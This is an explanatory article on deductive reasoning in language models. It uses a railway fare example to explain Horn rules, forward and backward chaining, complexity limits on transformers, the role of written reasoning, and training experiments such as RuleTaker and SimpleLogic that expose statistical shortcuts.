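# Can pre-trained language models reason deductively? Applying logical rules to new cases and keeping track of inferred facts

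## What deduction from rules requires

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. Someone who knows that a shop closes on public holidays, and that today is one, can conclude that the shop is closed. Much office work takes the same form, as when an official applies eligibility rules to an applicant or a clerk checks an expense claim against a travel policy. Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, can do this. The model must take facts and rules in plain text, apply the rules to a new case, and keep track of intermediate results for use in later steps. A correct answer alone is weak evidence of deduction, since a model can also reach one by recalling something similar from its training text.

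### Facts, rules and a worked example

A fact is a statement that the problem supplies as true, such as "Mira is a student". A rule is an if-then statement whose conclusion holds whenever all its conditions hold. An imaginary railway's fare policy gives a small example:

- Fact A: Mira is a student.
- Fact B: Mira is under 26.
- Rule 1: If someone is a student and under 26, that person holds a youth card.
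- Rule 2: If someone holds a youth card, that person pays half fare.
- Rule 3: If someone pays half fare and travels on a night train, that person pays a supplement.

"Mira holds a youth card" is not on the list, but it follows from Facts A and B by Rule 1. It is a derived fact, and once someone has derived it, they can use it like any listed fact, including as a premise for Rule 2.

All three rules are Horn rules, which have one or more conditions joined by "and" and a single conclusion with no "or" in it. If Rule 1 instead gave young students "a youth card or a rail pass", we could not conclude that Mira gets the card or that she gets the pass, and any further reasoning would have to cover both possibilities. With many such rules, the possibilities multiply. Reasoning in full propositional logic is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every problem. *On the Paradox of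 Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses only Horn rules in its test problems. For these rules, *Propositional Definite Clauses*, part of the online AI textbook at artint.info, gives a procedure whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule set.

The word "someone" can stand for any person, but it must stand for the same person throughout a rule. If Mira is a student and Omar is under 26, neither gets a card under Rule 1. Rules about two things need more care because the two can swap places, as in "X is a pupil of Y if Y teaches X." A reasoner that loses track of who is X will draw wrong conclusions even though each rule is simple.

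Each step therefore has two parts. Rule selection is finding the rule that applies now and the facts that satisfy it, and rule execution is drawing the conclusion. The distinction comes from *Symbolic Working Memory Enhances Language Models for Complex Rule Application* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which calls the two parts grounding and implementation. Selection takes little effort when there are three rules in a sensible order, but it takes most of the effort when there are sixty in random order and some are irrelevant.

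Deduction works out what follows from a given rule, while induction guesses a rule from examples. Shown the records of a hundred passengers, a person might notice that the card holders are all young students and guess at Rule 1, but the age limit might really be 25 or 27. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) made this distinction in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* when they built RuleTaker, an early and much-copied set of test problems. Each problem came with its own rules, so a model could not rely on rules it had picked up from earlier problems. Deduction also does not depend on whether the rules match the real world. If an actual railway gives youth cards up to the age of 28, that does not change what follows from Rule 1.

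### Forward and backward chaining

Forward chaining is one of two standard ways to work out what follows from Horn rules. It starts from the known facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

| Round | What is known at the start | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira is a student; Mira is under 26 | Mira holds a youth card (Rule 1) |
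| 2 | the above, plus the youth card | Mira pays half fare (Rule 2) |
| 3 | the above, plus half fare | nothing: Rule 3 also needs a night train |

The procedure stops after the third round with four facts, two of them derived. It never produces a false conclusion from true premises, and it derives every fact that follows from them.

Backward chaining starts from the question instead. To prove that Mira pays half fare, one looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds Rule 2, so the new goal is to prove that she holds a youth card. Rule 1 has that conclusion, so the goals become proving that she is a student and that she is under 26. Both are on the list of facts, so no goals remain and the answer is yes.

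The two methods agree on every answer but do different work to reach it. Forward chaining derives each fact once, including facts that are irrelevant to the question. Backward chaining considers only what is relevant, but it may prove the same thing several times and may have to backtrack. If the policy also had a rule that pensioners pay half fare, backward chaining might try that rule first, find no support for Mira being a pensioner, and return to Rule 2. It can also loop forever when two rules lead back to each other, unless it records the goals it has already tried.

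Proof depth is the number of rule applications on the longest branch of the shallowest proof. "Mira is a student" has depth 0 because it can be looked up. "Mira holds a youth card" has depth 1, and "Mira pays half fare" has depth 2. In forward chaining, a fact's depth is also the round in which it first appears.

Nearly every study of deduction in language models reports proof depth, which can mislead because it measures only the longest branch of the proof. If every rule in a proof has two conditions, and each condition needs a rule of its own, a proof of depth 3 takes 7 rule applications and a proof of depth 10 takes 1,023. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, built problems in which the proof uses every rule and fact. Their typical problem has about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) at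 depth 10 and about 62,000 at depth 22.

### When no proof exists

We can't prove that Mira pays a supplement. Only rule 3 has that conclusion, and it requires that she pay half fare and travel on a night train. She does pay half fare, but there is no fact that she travels on a night train and no rule from which to derive it. Someone who checks the night train condition first sees this at once, while someone who starts with the fare derives two facts before finding it.

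When a statement cannot be derived, whether it counts as false or unknown depends on a convention. Under a closed-world reading, the facts and rules contain everything relevant, so anything they do not imply is false, and Mira pays no supplement. People read a railway timetable this way, assuming that a train not listed does not run. Under an open-world reading, the facts and rules may be incomplete, so the right answer is "unknown". A medical form that mentions no allergy is better read this way. Horn rules on their own support only the open-world reading, since no set of them ever implies that something is false. The closed-world reading adds the assumption, spelled out in artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, that the rules and facts cover all the ways each statement could be true.

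Under the closed-world assumption, new information can cancel an old conclusion, which never happens with Horn rules alone. If someone adds that Mira is on a night train, "Mira pays no supplement" changes from true to false. The effect spreads further when rules have negative conditions, such as "if someone does not pay half fare, that person pays full fare". If someone deletes the fact that Mira is a student, it follows that Mira pays full fare, and restoring the fact cancels that conclusion.

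This convention changes which answers a test marks as correct. Clark and colleagues used the closed-world reading, so "Mira pays a supplement" would count as false. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) has problems of the same type under both readings. In its open-world version, "false" is correct only when the negation follows, for instance from an extra rule that card holders never pay supplements. Without such a rule, the answer to the Mira question would be "unknown". A model that answers "false" is therefore right on one test and wrong on the other, even if its reasoning is the same. Random guessing also scores about a half on the two-answer test and about a third on the three-answer one, so percentages from the two are not directly comparable.

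### Language models, direct answers and written reasoning

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, it works on tokens. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network in which every token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes a list of numbers that represents the token, using the surrounding text. How the layers do this depends on the model's weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

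In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The model's stored knowledge is what it can then recall without help, such as who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Fine-tuning changes the weights again by training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A prompt is the text that a user gives to the trained model, such as Mira's fare rules typed into a chatbot. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a prompt changes only the context and the network's internal activity, not the weights.

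Many early experiments on deduction used a different kind of transformer, such as BERT and RoBERTa. These models learn by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides, and they do not write continuations. Researchers usually fine-tune them to classify inputs, here as "true" or "false".

Many results depend on whether the model answers directly, meaning that it produces its answer at once, with no intermediate text. Clark and colleagues' version of RoBERTa always answers this way. It takes in the facts, rules and statement and outputs a single number, with anything above zero counting as "true". Any deduction has to happen in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

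Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that a model produces before its answer. On the fare question, a model might write, "Mira is a student and under 26, so Mira holds a youth card. Card holders pay half fare, so the answer is yes." The model computes each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written, so later steps can use "Mira holds a youth card" much as if it had been in the prompt. Tafjord and colleagues used this principle to build a system that does forward chaining. They fine-tuned a model to produce one new conclusion at a time, added each conclusion to the list of facts, and ran the model again until it had nothing to add.

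In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), small transformers trained on worked steps learned to write out intermediate conclusions and reuse them, while training on yes/no answers alone made the procedure much harder to learn. Developers have since trained reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for correct final answers), to write at length before they answer. Several companies show users only a summary of this text, which limits what outsiders can check.

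### Two things called forgetting

The literature uses "forgetting" for two unrelated failures.

Further training can make a model lose stored knowledge. For example, a model that can name the capital of Portugal may be unable to do so after a developer fine-tunes it on thousands of fare puzzles. To measure this loss, researchers question the model before and after on facts that the new training did not touch. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) sorted facts into those the model reliably recalled and those it did not know, fine-tuned the model on a mixture, and used accuracy on a separate set of well-known facts to measure how much knowledge survived. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2022) did something similar for models fine-tuned on deduction in *Can Pretrained Language Models (Yet) Reason Deductively?*. A drop in accuracy shows that the model no longer produces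 a fact, but not that the fact is gone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts collapsed during fine-tuning on new ones and then came back, although the training never showed the old facts again.

The other failure is losing track of a derived fact during a single deduction. A model writes that Mira holds a youth card, and twenty lines later it treats Mira as a passenger without one, or doesn't use the card when Rule 2 requires it. The weights have not changed, and the statement is still in the text. Fine-tuning experiments cannot detect this failure, so researchers make the deduction longer, shuffle the rules, or compare the written steps with a correct derivation. A correct final answer can also hide the failure. A model that concludes "Mira pays no supplement, because Mira has no youth card" gets the closed-world answer right but contradicts a fact it could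 have derived in one step.

Either failure can occur without the other. A fine-tuned model may forget the capitals it knew and still solve fare puzzles perfectly, while a model that nobody has retrained may recall every capital but lose track of Mira's card partway through a puzzle. A remedy for the first failure, such as mixing old facts into the new training data, would not obviously help with the second.

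### What would count as having learned a rule

A model that can apply Rule 1 should apply it in the same way to Mira, Omar, or a passenger with a made-up name. Reordering the sentences should not change the answer, nor should rewording that keeps the meaning, such as "youth cards go to every student below the age of 26". The answer should change when the facts do. Without Mira's age, for example, it no longer follows that she gets the card. A model that can handle two steps of reasoning should also handle twelve.

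The correct procedure for deduction is the same for every problem, however the problem was generated. Zhang and colleagues generated puzzles of one type by two methods and reasoned that a model that had learned the procedure would do well on both sets, whichever it had trained on. A model that does well only on puzzles like those in its training has learned something else, perhaps a shortcut, meaning a statistical regularity that predicts the right label without deduction. One shortcut in their data was the number of rules. Puzzles with more rules have more provable statements, so a model can do better than guessing by counting the rules.

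Al-Negheimish and colleagues apply the same argument to depth: a model with a robust version of backward chaining should not break down just because the chain is longer than in earlier tests. This is a severe standard if taken literally. People with pencil and paper would also make a mistake somewhere in a 62,000-token problem, and we learn less about a model from a failure at depth 20 than from one at depth 2. But the standard is not unreasonable for a computer, since a conventional Prolog interpreter took half a second on the largest of these problems.

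Several kinds of evidence help show how well language models meet these requirements. Mathematical proofs establish what a transformer of a given size could compute, but not whether training would produce the necessary weights. Experiments that train models on invented rules let researchers control exactly what the model has seen, though usually at a small scale. Tests of prompted models cover the systems people use, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Other researchers check models' written reasoning line by line, or trace the activity inside a network while it applies a rule. Some test models on real regulations, whose wording is far messier than the fare policy's. Some developers also use conventional programs for part of the work, either a solver, which follows a fixed procedure to decide what follows from formal statements, or a proof checker, which verifies each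 step of a formal proof.

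## What theory says a transformer can compute

A transformer with the right weights can carry out forward chaining exactly, at least on small problems, and the proof gives those weights explicitly. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory or parallel steps they need. Under its standard assumptions, no transformer that answers directly can solve every Horn problem, however it is trained. This limit does not apply if the model can write out intermediate steps first.

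### Forward chaining inside the layers

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues covers only problems about a single person, Alice, and between 5 and 30 adjectives that may or may not apply to her. Each problem has at most four times as many rules as adjectives, each rule has one to three conditions, and every sentence follows a template. Some setting of the weights lets a BERT with n layers solve every such problem that takes at most n − 2 rounds of forward chaining. One layer parses the text, one outputs the answer, and each layer in between performs one round.

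Mira's fare problem fits this format, since it also concerns one person. The first layer turns each rule into a record with four slots, three for conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a signature, a list of numbers that identifies a statement such as "holds a youth card". It also holds a number that is 1 for true and 0 for false. Spare condition slots get a dummy condition that is always true. A fact becomes a rule with only dummy conditions. The question becomes a rule with the same statement as its condition and conclusion ("if Mira pays half fare, Mira pays half fare"), and the answer will appear in its conclusion slot.

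Every transformer layer has two parts. In the attention part, each token takes in information from other tokens, giving more weight to those whose vectors match its own in a learned way. In the feed-forward part, a small network processes each token separately.

In Zhang and colleagues' construction, an attention layer compares the signature in each condition slot with the conclusions of all the records and copies the truth value of the one that matches. Several rules may share a conclusion, and one successful rule is enough, so a small bonus makes the lookup favour a record that is already true. If no fact or rule supplies a condition, such as "travels on a night train", the lookup would find no match, so the first layer also creates a record that marks the condition false.

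The feed-forward part then adds up the three truth values. Attention blurs them slightly, so that a true condition arrives as a number between 0.8 and 1 and a false one as a number between 0 and 0.2. Three true conditions therefore sum to at least 2.4, while two true ones and a false one reach 2.2 at most. If s is the sum, the layer sets the conclusion to

10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)]

where ReLU(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. This comes to 0 when s is 2.3 or less and to 1 when s is 2.4 or more, so the conclusion turns true exactly when all its conditions are true.

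Here is what a four-layer network does with the question whether Mira pays half fare.

| Layer | What happens | Marked true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network builds the records | student; under 26 |
| 2 | Both conditions of Rule 1 hold | the above, plus youth card |
| 3 | The condition of Rule 2 holds | the above, plus half fare |
| 4 | The question's record copies the value for half fare | the answer is "true" |

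Four layers are exactly enough, because "Mira pays half fare" has depth 2. If the question were about the supplement, the sum for Rule 3 would never pass 2.2, because the statement about the night train stays false. The network would answer "false", which is correct under the closed-world reading. Zhang and colleagues programmed their weights into the standard 12-layer BERT, and it solved every problem up to depth 10.

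A layer processes all the rules at once, so a round in which twenty rules fire takes no more layers than a round in which one does. The number of layers therefore limits the depth of the proof but not the number of rule applications. The middle layers have identical weights, so the network works as a loop with a fixed number of iterations.

### The limit on direct answers

A cleverer arrangement of the weights might fit more deduction into each layer than this construction does. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit that applies to every arrangement. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that carry signals from input to output. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth is fixed, their gates can count (a gate might switch on when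 at least five of its inputs are on), and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. With enough processors working in parallel, these problems take the same time to solve however long the input is.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ when it answers directly. They assumed that the precision of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Real models are more restricted, since they use 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) showed that the limit holds even at precision far beyond what is practical.

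Horn deduction appears to lie outside TC⁰. It belongs to P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a power of the input length, and it is complete for P, which means that a simple procedure can translate any other problem in P into it. Roughly, this works because Horn rules can describe a running program, using rules such as "if the program is at line 3 at step 5 and cell 8 holds a 1, then cell 9 holds a 0 at step 6". The program outputs "yes" exactly when a particular fact follows from the rules. If a transformer of fixed depth could directly determine whether a given fact follows from any set of Horn rules, every problem in P would be in TC⁰.

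The conclusion therefore assumes that TC⁰ and P are different. Complexity theorists generally believe this, because otherwise every efficient program could be rearranged to run in constant parallel time. It was unproved when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote in 2022, but that may change, given how fast the field is now moving. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both just released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a separation of two algebraic classes that had been open since the late 1970s.

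Horn deduction is hard for a transformer, even though a conventional program does it in time proportional to the size of the rule set. The program takes small steps one after another for as long as necessary, while the transformer does many computations at once but only as many rounds in sequence as it has layers. This suits problems that split into independent parts, which a long derivation does not.

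### Chains of single-condition rules

The obstacle is milder if every rule has just one condition, like Rule 2. We can draw each statement as a dot and each rule as an arrow from its condition to its conclusion. Deciding whether a statement follows then means checking whether a path of arrows leads to it from a given fact.

Forward chaining moves along the path one arrow per round, so a chain of 1,000 rules takes 1,000 rounds. A faster method adds an arrow from A to C whenever A leads to B and B leads to C. The longest arrows span two rules after one round, four after two, and eight after three, so ten rounds cover a chain of 1,000 rules and twenty cover a chain of a million. This takes more storage, because the network must keep an arrow for every pair of statements that a path connects.

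The number of rounds still grows very slowly with the length of the chain, so a fixed number of layers will eventually be too few. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list path-finding among the problems that a transformer can't solve directly, assuming that TC⁰ differs from NL, the class for which path-finding is complete. This limit matters little in practice. If each layer performed one doubling, 30 layers would cover a chain of a billion rules.

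The method fails when rules have more than one condition. Under Rule 3, an arrow from "pays half fare" to "pays a supplement" is valid only if Mira travels on a night train. Determining whether she does may take a long derivation, which may depend on others. One could record the new arrow with its unproven conditions, but their number grows quickly. If every rule has two conditions, a shortcut across two rounds has 4 conditions, one across four rounds has 16, and one across eight rounds has 256. Horn deduction is complete for P, which complexity theorists take as strong evidence that no general method avoids the long sequence of rounds.

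### Written steps as memory

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers runs all its layers again for every token. It can use derived facts it has already written just as it uses facts in the prompt, so each new line takes only a shallow computation to find one more applicable rule and write its conclusion.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe the gain as an increase in effective depth. Each output feeds into the next pass through the layers, so the total depth of computation grows with the length of the text. Their clearest case is arithmetic. For any chosen maximum length of expression, they constructed a five-layer network that writes out a correct evaluation step by step, and its width does not depend on that length. No network of fixed depth can give the result directly at every length, even if its width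 grows polynomially with the length. This second result assumes that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. That assumption is somewhat stronger than the one about P.

How much the model needs to write depends on the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper gives the following results for an input of n tokens, again under the usual assumptions.

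| Tokens written before the answer | What this allows |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| about log n | possibly slightly more, but neither path-finding nor Horn deduction |
| about n | any process that reads the input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in |
| about n² | path-finding, and so single-condition rules |
| any fixed power of n | every problem in P, including Horn deduction, and nothing beyond P |

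A few words of preamble don't help. For an input of 60,000 tokens, log n is about 16, and the authors knew of no concrete reasoning problem where that much writing would make a difference.

For the larger amounts, they showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each token the transformer writes records only what changed in one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a cell, the transformer attends to the most recent token that records a write to that cell. The text is the machine's entire memory, so the network's internal values need not carry anything from one step to the next. In forward chaining, the derived facts play the same role as these tokens.

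These constructions use an idealised transformer, in which attention is spread evenly over the selected tokens and is zero elsewhere, and one of the normalisation steps is more flexible than in standard models. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses circuits instead, and also finds that a transformer of bounded depth and precision becomes strictly more powerful when it can write out a number of steps polynomial in the input length.

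A transformer's layers can apply many rules in one round, but a model that keeps track of inferred facts in its text has to write them one after another. A proof of depth 10 with 1,023 rule applications takes ten rounds inside the network but 1,023 written conclusions. Merrill and Sabharwal think that the amounts of writing their theorem allows would often be impractical with a large model. Written forward chaining also has to fit into the context window, the longest text that the model can process at once.

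### Rules with "or" in the conclusion

Even with no cap on the number of written steps, a transformer faces a known limit. Once rules can include alternatives such as "a youth card or a rail pass", or use "not" freely, the task becomes satisfiability, which means deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the statements makes all the rules and facts hold. To test whether a statement follows, we add its opposite to the rules and facts. If no assignment then makes them all hold, the statement follows.

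Satisfiability is NP-complete, and thirty independent either-or choices already give more than a billion combinations. Written reasoning of polynomial length can't go beyond P, so it can't settle every satisfiability problem unless P equals NP. That question was still open when Aaronson wrote on 24 November 2026, and he put the probability that the two differ at 96%. How long the worst case takes is less clear than it used to be, because shortly before he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time for satisfiability must grow exponentially with the number of statements.

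Worst-case difficulty is also a poor guide to typical difficulty. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) point out that most satisfiability problems need not be hard. With few constraints per statement, almost any assignment works, and with many, a contradiction turns up quickly. The hard problems fall in a narrow range between, so Richardson and Sabharwal drew their test problems from there. They also found only the easiest kinds of deduction in the standard RuleTaker problems, even though RuleTaker's rule language can express very hard cases.

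### What the proofs leave open

The same caution applies to the limit on direct answers, which holds for sufficiently long inputs but does not specify a length at which a particular network must begin to fail. The BERT with hand-set weights that solves every problem up to depth 10 is consistent with this limit, because those problems have at most 30 adjectives. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their 2022 result does not rule out transformers solving hard problems when the input is small.

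The limit also concerns exact solutions, so a network that fails on a single problem has not solved the task, even if it is right on nearly every problem anyone would pose. The TC⁰ limit therefore does not explain a model's errors on a six-step puzzle, since a model with dozens of layers has room for six rounds of forward chaining. How accuracy changes with depth has to be measured.

A limit that holds for all possible weights applies to every trained model. The positive results prove only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Zhang and colleagues note this reservation about their theorem, as do Merrill and Sabharwal about their results on written reasoning.

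*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) summarises earlier theoretical work on learning by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. In that work, gradient descent needs exponentially many updates to learn inherently serial functions from direct answers but can learn them efficiently from written steps. That would make written reasoning easier to learn as well as more powerful. Training experiments are needed to find out whether a real network, given plenty of solved puzzles, learns anything like the hand-written weights.

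## Training models on invented rules

When a program generates the facts and rules, experimenters can test a network on thousands of puzzles of a kind it was not trained on. However, the puzzles are written in stilted language and don't resemble real documents. Most of the networks are also small, so these experiments are better evidence about what networks can learn from training than about what current chatbots can do.

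### RuleTaker

Clark and colleagues built RuleTaker to test whether a transformer could learn to give the same answers as a logic program. For each puzzle, their program randomly generated up to 16 facts and 9 rules, ran forward chaining to find everything that followed, and picked statements to ask about, half true and half false. Templates turned the logic into simple English. In one puzzle, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true at proof depth 2. Other puzzles concern animals that chase, eat or like one another. Half of all puzzles contain "not".

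The experiment used five sets of 100,000 questions, with maximum proof depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. No collection of facts and rules appeared in both the training and the test data. A separate copy of RoBERTa was fine-tuned on each set, and every copy then answered the same test questions, which went up to depth 5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Depth of the question | Trained to depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
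|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

On new puzzles no deeper than those in its training, every copy scored above 98%. At depth 5, the copy trained to depth 3 still scored 97.6%, which suggests that it had learned a procedure it could repeat. The copy trained to depth 2 scored only 37.2%, worse than random guessing. The copy trained on depth 0 had learned to call everything false unless the text stated it outright. A milder version of this habit probably explains the low score of the copy trained to depth 2, since most of the deep questions have the answer "true".

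Clark and colleagues described their models as limited "soft theorem provers". They claimed that a transformer can reliably imitate the input-output behavior of a formal reasoner. They left open whether it was "actually" reasoning, and what that would mean for a neural network.

Some of their other tests justify the caution. They took provable statements and deleted sentences that the proofs needed, one at a time and over 20,000 times in all, which should have made the statements unprovable. The copy trained to depth 5 changed its answer to "false" in 81% of the cases it had originally got right. In the rest it still answered "true", as if Mira still got her youth card after the fact about her age had gone. When they deleted an irrelevant sentence, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time.

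The trained models were also tested on puzzles that the generator had not written. They were almost perfect on a well-known logic puzzle about birds and ostriches. On the largest of four rule sets about electrical circuits, the model trained to depth 5 scored 76.7%, while the model trained to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Nearly all the errors at greater depths involved a type of false statement that the generator had almost never produced.

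Wording also mattered. Crowdworkers rewrote the facts and rules in their own words, so a list of Alan's attributes might become "Alan is on the young side, but rough." The model trained to depth 5 scored 66.6% on these paraphrases overall and 25.4% on questions of depth 4. A model trained on other paraphrases reached 98.8%, so the network could learn to handle varied wording but had not learned to do so from the templates.

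Another experiment replaced each word in the depth-3 data with a random word, using the same replacement every time the word appeared. The logic was unchanged, so a conventional program would have done equally well on both versions, but RoBERTa's accuracy after training fell from 99.3% to 83.3%. Its knowledge of ordinary English was evidently helping it learn the task.

### The same puzzles from two generators

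All the scores in the table come from puzzles produced by one generator. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues asked what would happen if a different generator produced puzzles from the same space. Their puzzles, called SimpleLogic, are the ones about Alice and her adjectives, for which they had also set a BERT's weights by hand.

They did not draw puzzles uniformly from the space, because more than 99.99% of the draws would have had the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Instead, they used two other methods, either of which can produce any puzzle in the space.

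The rule-first method picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and then uses forward chaining to work out whether the statement follows. The label-first method first sets which adjectives are true of Alice and which are false, then generates facts and rules that agree with those labels. For example, if Alice is kind but not brave, it can't use the rule "if kind, then brave".

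The researchers trained a standard BERT on hundreds of thousands of puzzles from each method, with equal numbers at every depth from 0 to 6. They trained another on a mixture. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rule-first | rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| rule-first | label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
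| label-first | label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| label-first | rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| both | both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| both | modified label-first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

Each network is nearly perfect on puzzles from its own generator. The one trained on rule-first puzzles drops to 57.3% at depth 6 on label-first puzzles. The one trained on label-first puzzles does even worse on rule-first puzzles, though it does better at depth 6 than at depth 2. It was therefore not applying rules one after another, because deeper questions would then have been harder.

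Training a network on a mixture of puzzles, to give it a broader sample, did not solve the problem, as the last two rows show. The authors changed the label-first generator slightly, so that statements tended to have more alternative proofs, and the accuracy of the network trained on the mixture fell to 55.2%. They found no sign that adding more kinds of puzzle to the training data would eventually produce a network that had learned the procedure.

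This result also makes RuleTaker's depth table weaker evidence of a general procedure than it seemed in 2020. The depth-5 puzzles come from the same generator as the depth-3 puzzles and share their statistical patterns. Zhang and colleagues did not retest the RuleTaker models, so this is an argument by analogy, although the blind spot in the circuit puzzles fits it well.

### Why counting rules works

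The networks had learned shortcuts. In SimpleLogic's rule-first data, for example, the number of rules in a puzzle can help predict its answer. The answer is "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules, but for 92.7% of puzzles with 80 rules. A model that always answered "true" to the 80-rule puzzles would appear to reason well without reading any of the rules.

Adding rules never cancels a conclusion that follows from Horn rules, so the number of rules will help predict the answer in almost any collection not deliberately designed to prevent this. How much it helps differs between generators, so a network that has tuned its guesses to one will be wrong more often on another.

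To check that BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rule-first data in which "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. The network trained on the original data scored 95.5% on ordinary rule-first puzzles of depth 6 but 88.3% on the balanced ones. Training on the balanced data instead raised accuracy on label-first puzzles of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the failure remained.

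Other shortcuts remain. More facts also make more statements provable, and a rule with three conditions fires less often than a rule with one, so the number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule both help predict whether a statement is provable. Some regularities may be too complicated for a person to describe, and a network can combine several of them.

Completely balancing the data is impractical because combinations of features must be balanced too. Among rule-first puzzles with exactly 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true" and only 9.2% have the answer "false". Balancing them without shrinking the data set requires generating about 0.5 / 0.092, or roughly 5.5, times as many puzzles and discarding most of them. If the average number of conditions also lies in a certain narrow range, 97.5% of the answers are "true" and the factor is 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules,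 99.1% are "true" and the factor is about 56.

That is what a single combination of three known features requires. Even for the rule count alone, the researchers had to generate ten times the data, 5.6 million puzzles, and they gave up on puzzles with more than 80 rules. They concluded that sampling cannot remove all such regularities from the training data. A network might still be able to learn to deduce from examples, but a high score on held-out puzzles from the same source is not enough to establish that it has.

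### Paired puzzles and a combined objective

Vompa and Tammet (2026) tried to make the shortcuts useless rather than remove them through sampling. They trained small transformers from scratch on rule-first puzzles with up to 30 statements and a depth of at most 6, then tested them on label-first puzzles as well. The networks did not have to read English because each statement was a single token, marked in the input as a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

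Their method turns each training puzzle into a pair with opposite answers and nearly identical statistics. Suppose a puzzle's rules, including one about youth cards, imply that Mira pays half fare. The program replaces the youth-card rule with one that has the same conclusion but conditions Mira doesn't meet, which changes the answer but not the number of rules. If the original statement can't be proved, the program adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule. In the rule-first data, including the pairs reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019, where 0 means no linear relation.

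Paired puzzles on their own made direct answers much less accurate. An 8-layer network trained without pairs scored 87.9% on rule-first puzzles, while one trained with pairs scored 55.7%, little better than guessing. Vompa and Tammet argue that the first network had relied on the shortcuts. Once these were gone, only a "true" or "false" at the end of each puzzle gave the network too little to learn from.

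The network succeeded when it was trained on two tasks at once. After each puzzle, it had to produce a direct answer and, separately, a written forward-chaining derivation. Restricted attention kept the direct answer from drawing on the derivation, so the network could not copy the derivation's result. But both tasks used the same weights, and the steps the network learned for the derivation apparently helped with the direct answer too. Vompa and Tammet also let the network read the puzzle in both directions, so it could use later facts when processing earlier rules.

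They trained 16 versions of the 8-layer network to measure what each ingredient contributed. On label-first puzzles of depth 6 or less, the combined objective added 18.9 percentage points to direct accuracy on average, and reading in both directions added 8.4. Paired puzzles added 7.1 points with the combined objective but gave no measurable gain without it.

Next they made the networks deeper. These are the accuracies on label-first puzzles with up to 30 statements, for networks trained with all three ingredients.

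| Layers | Direct, depth up to 6 | Written, depth up to 6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Written, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

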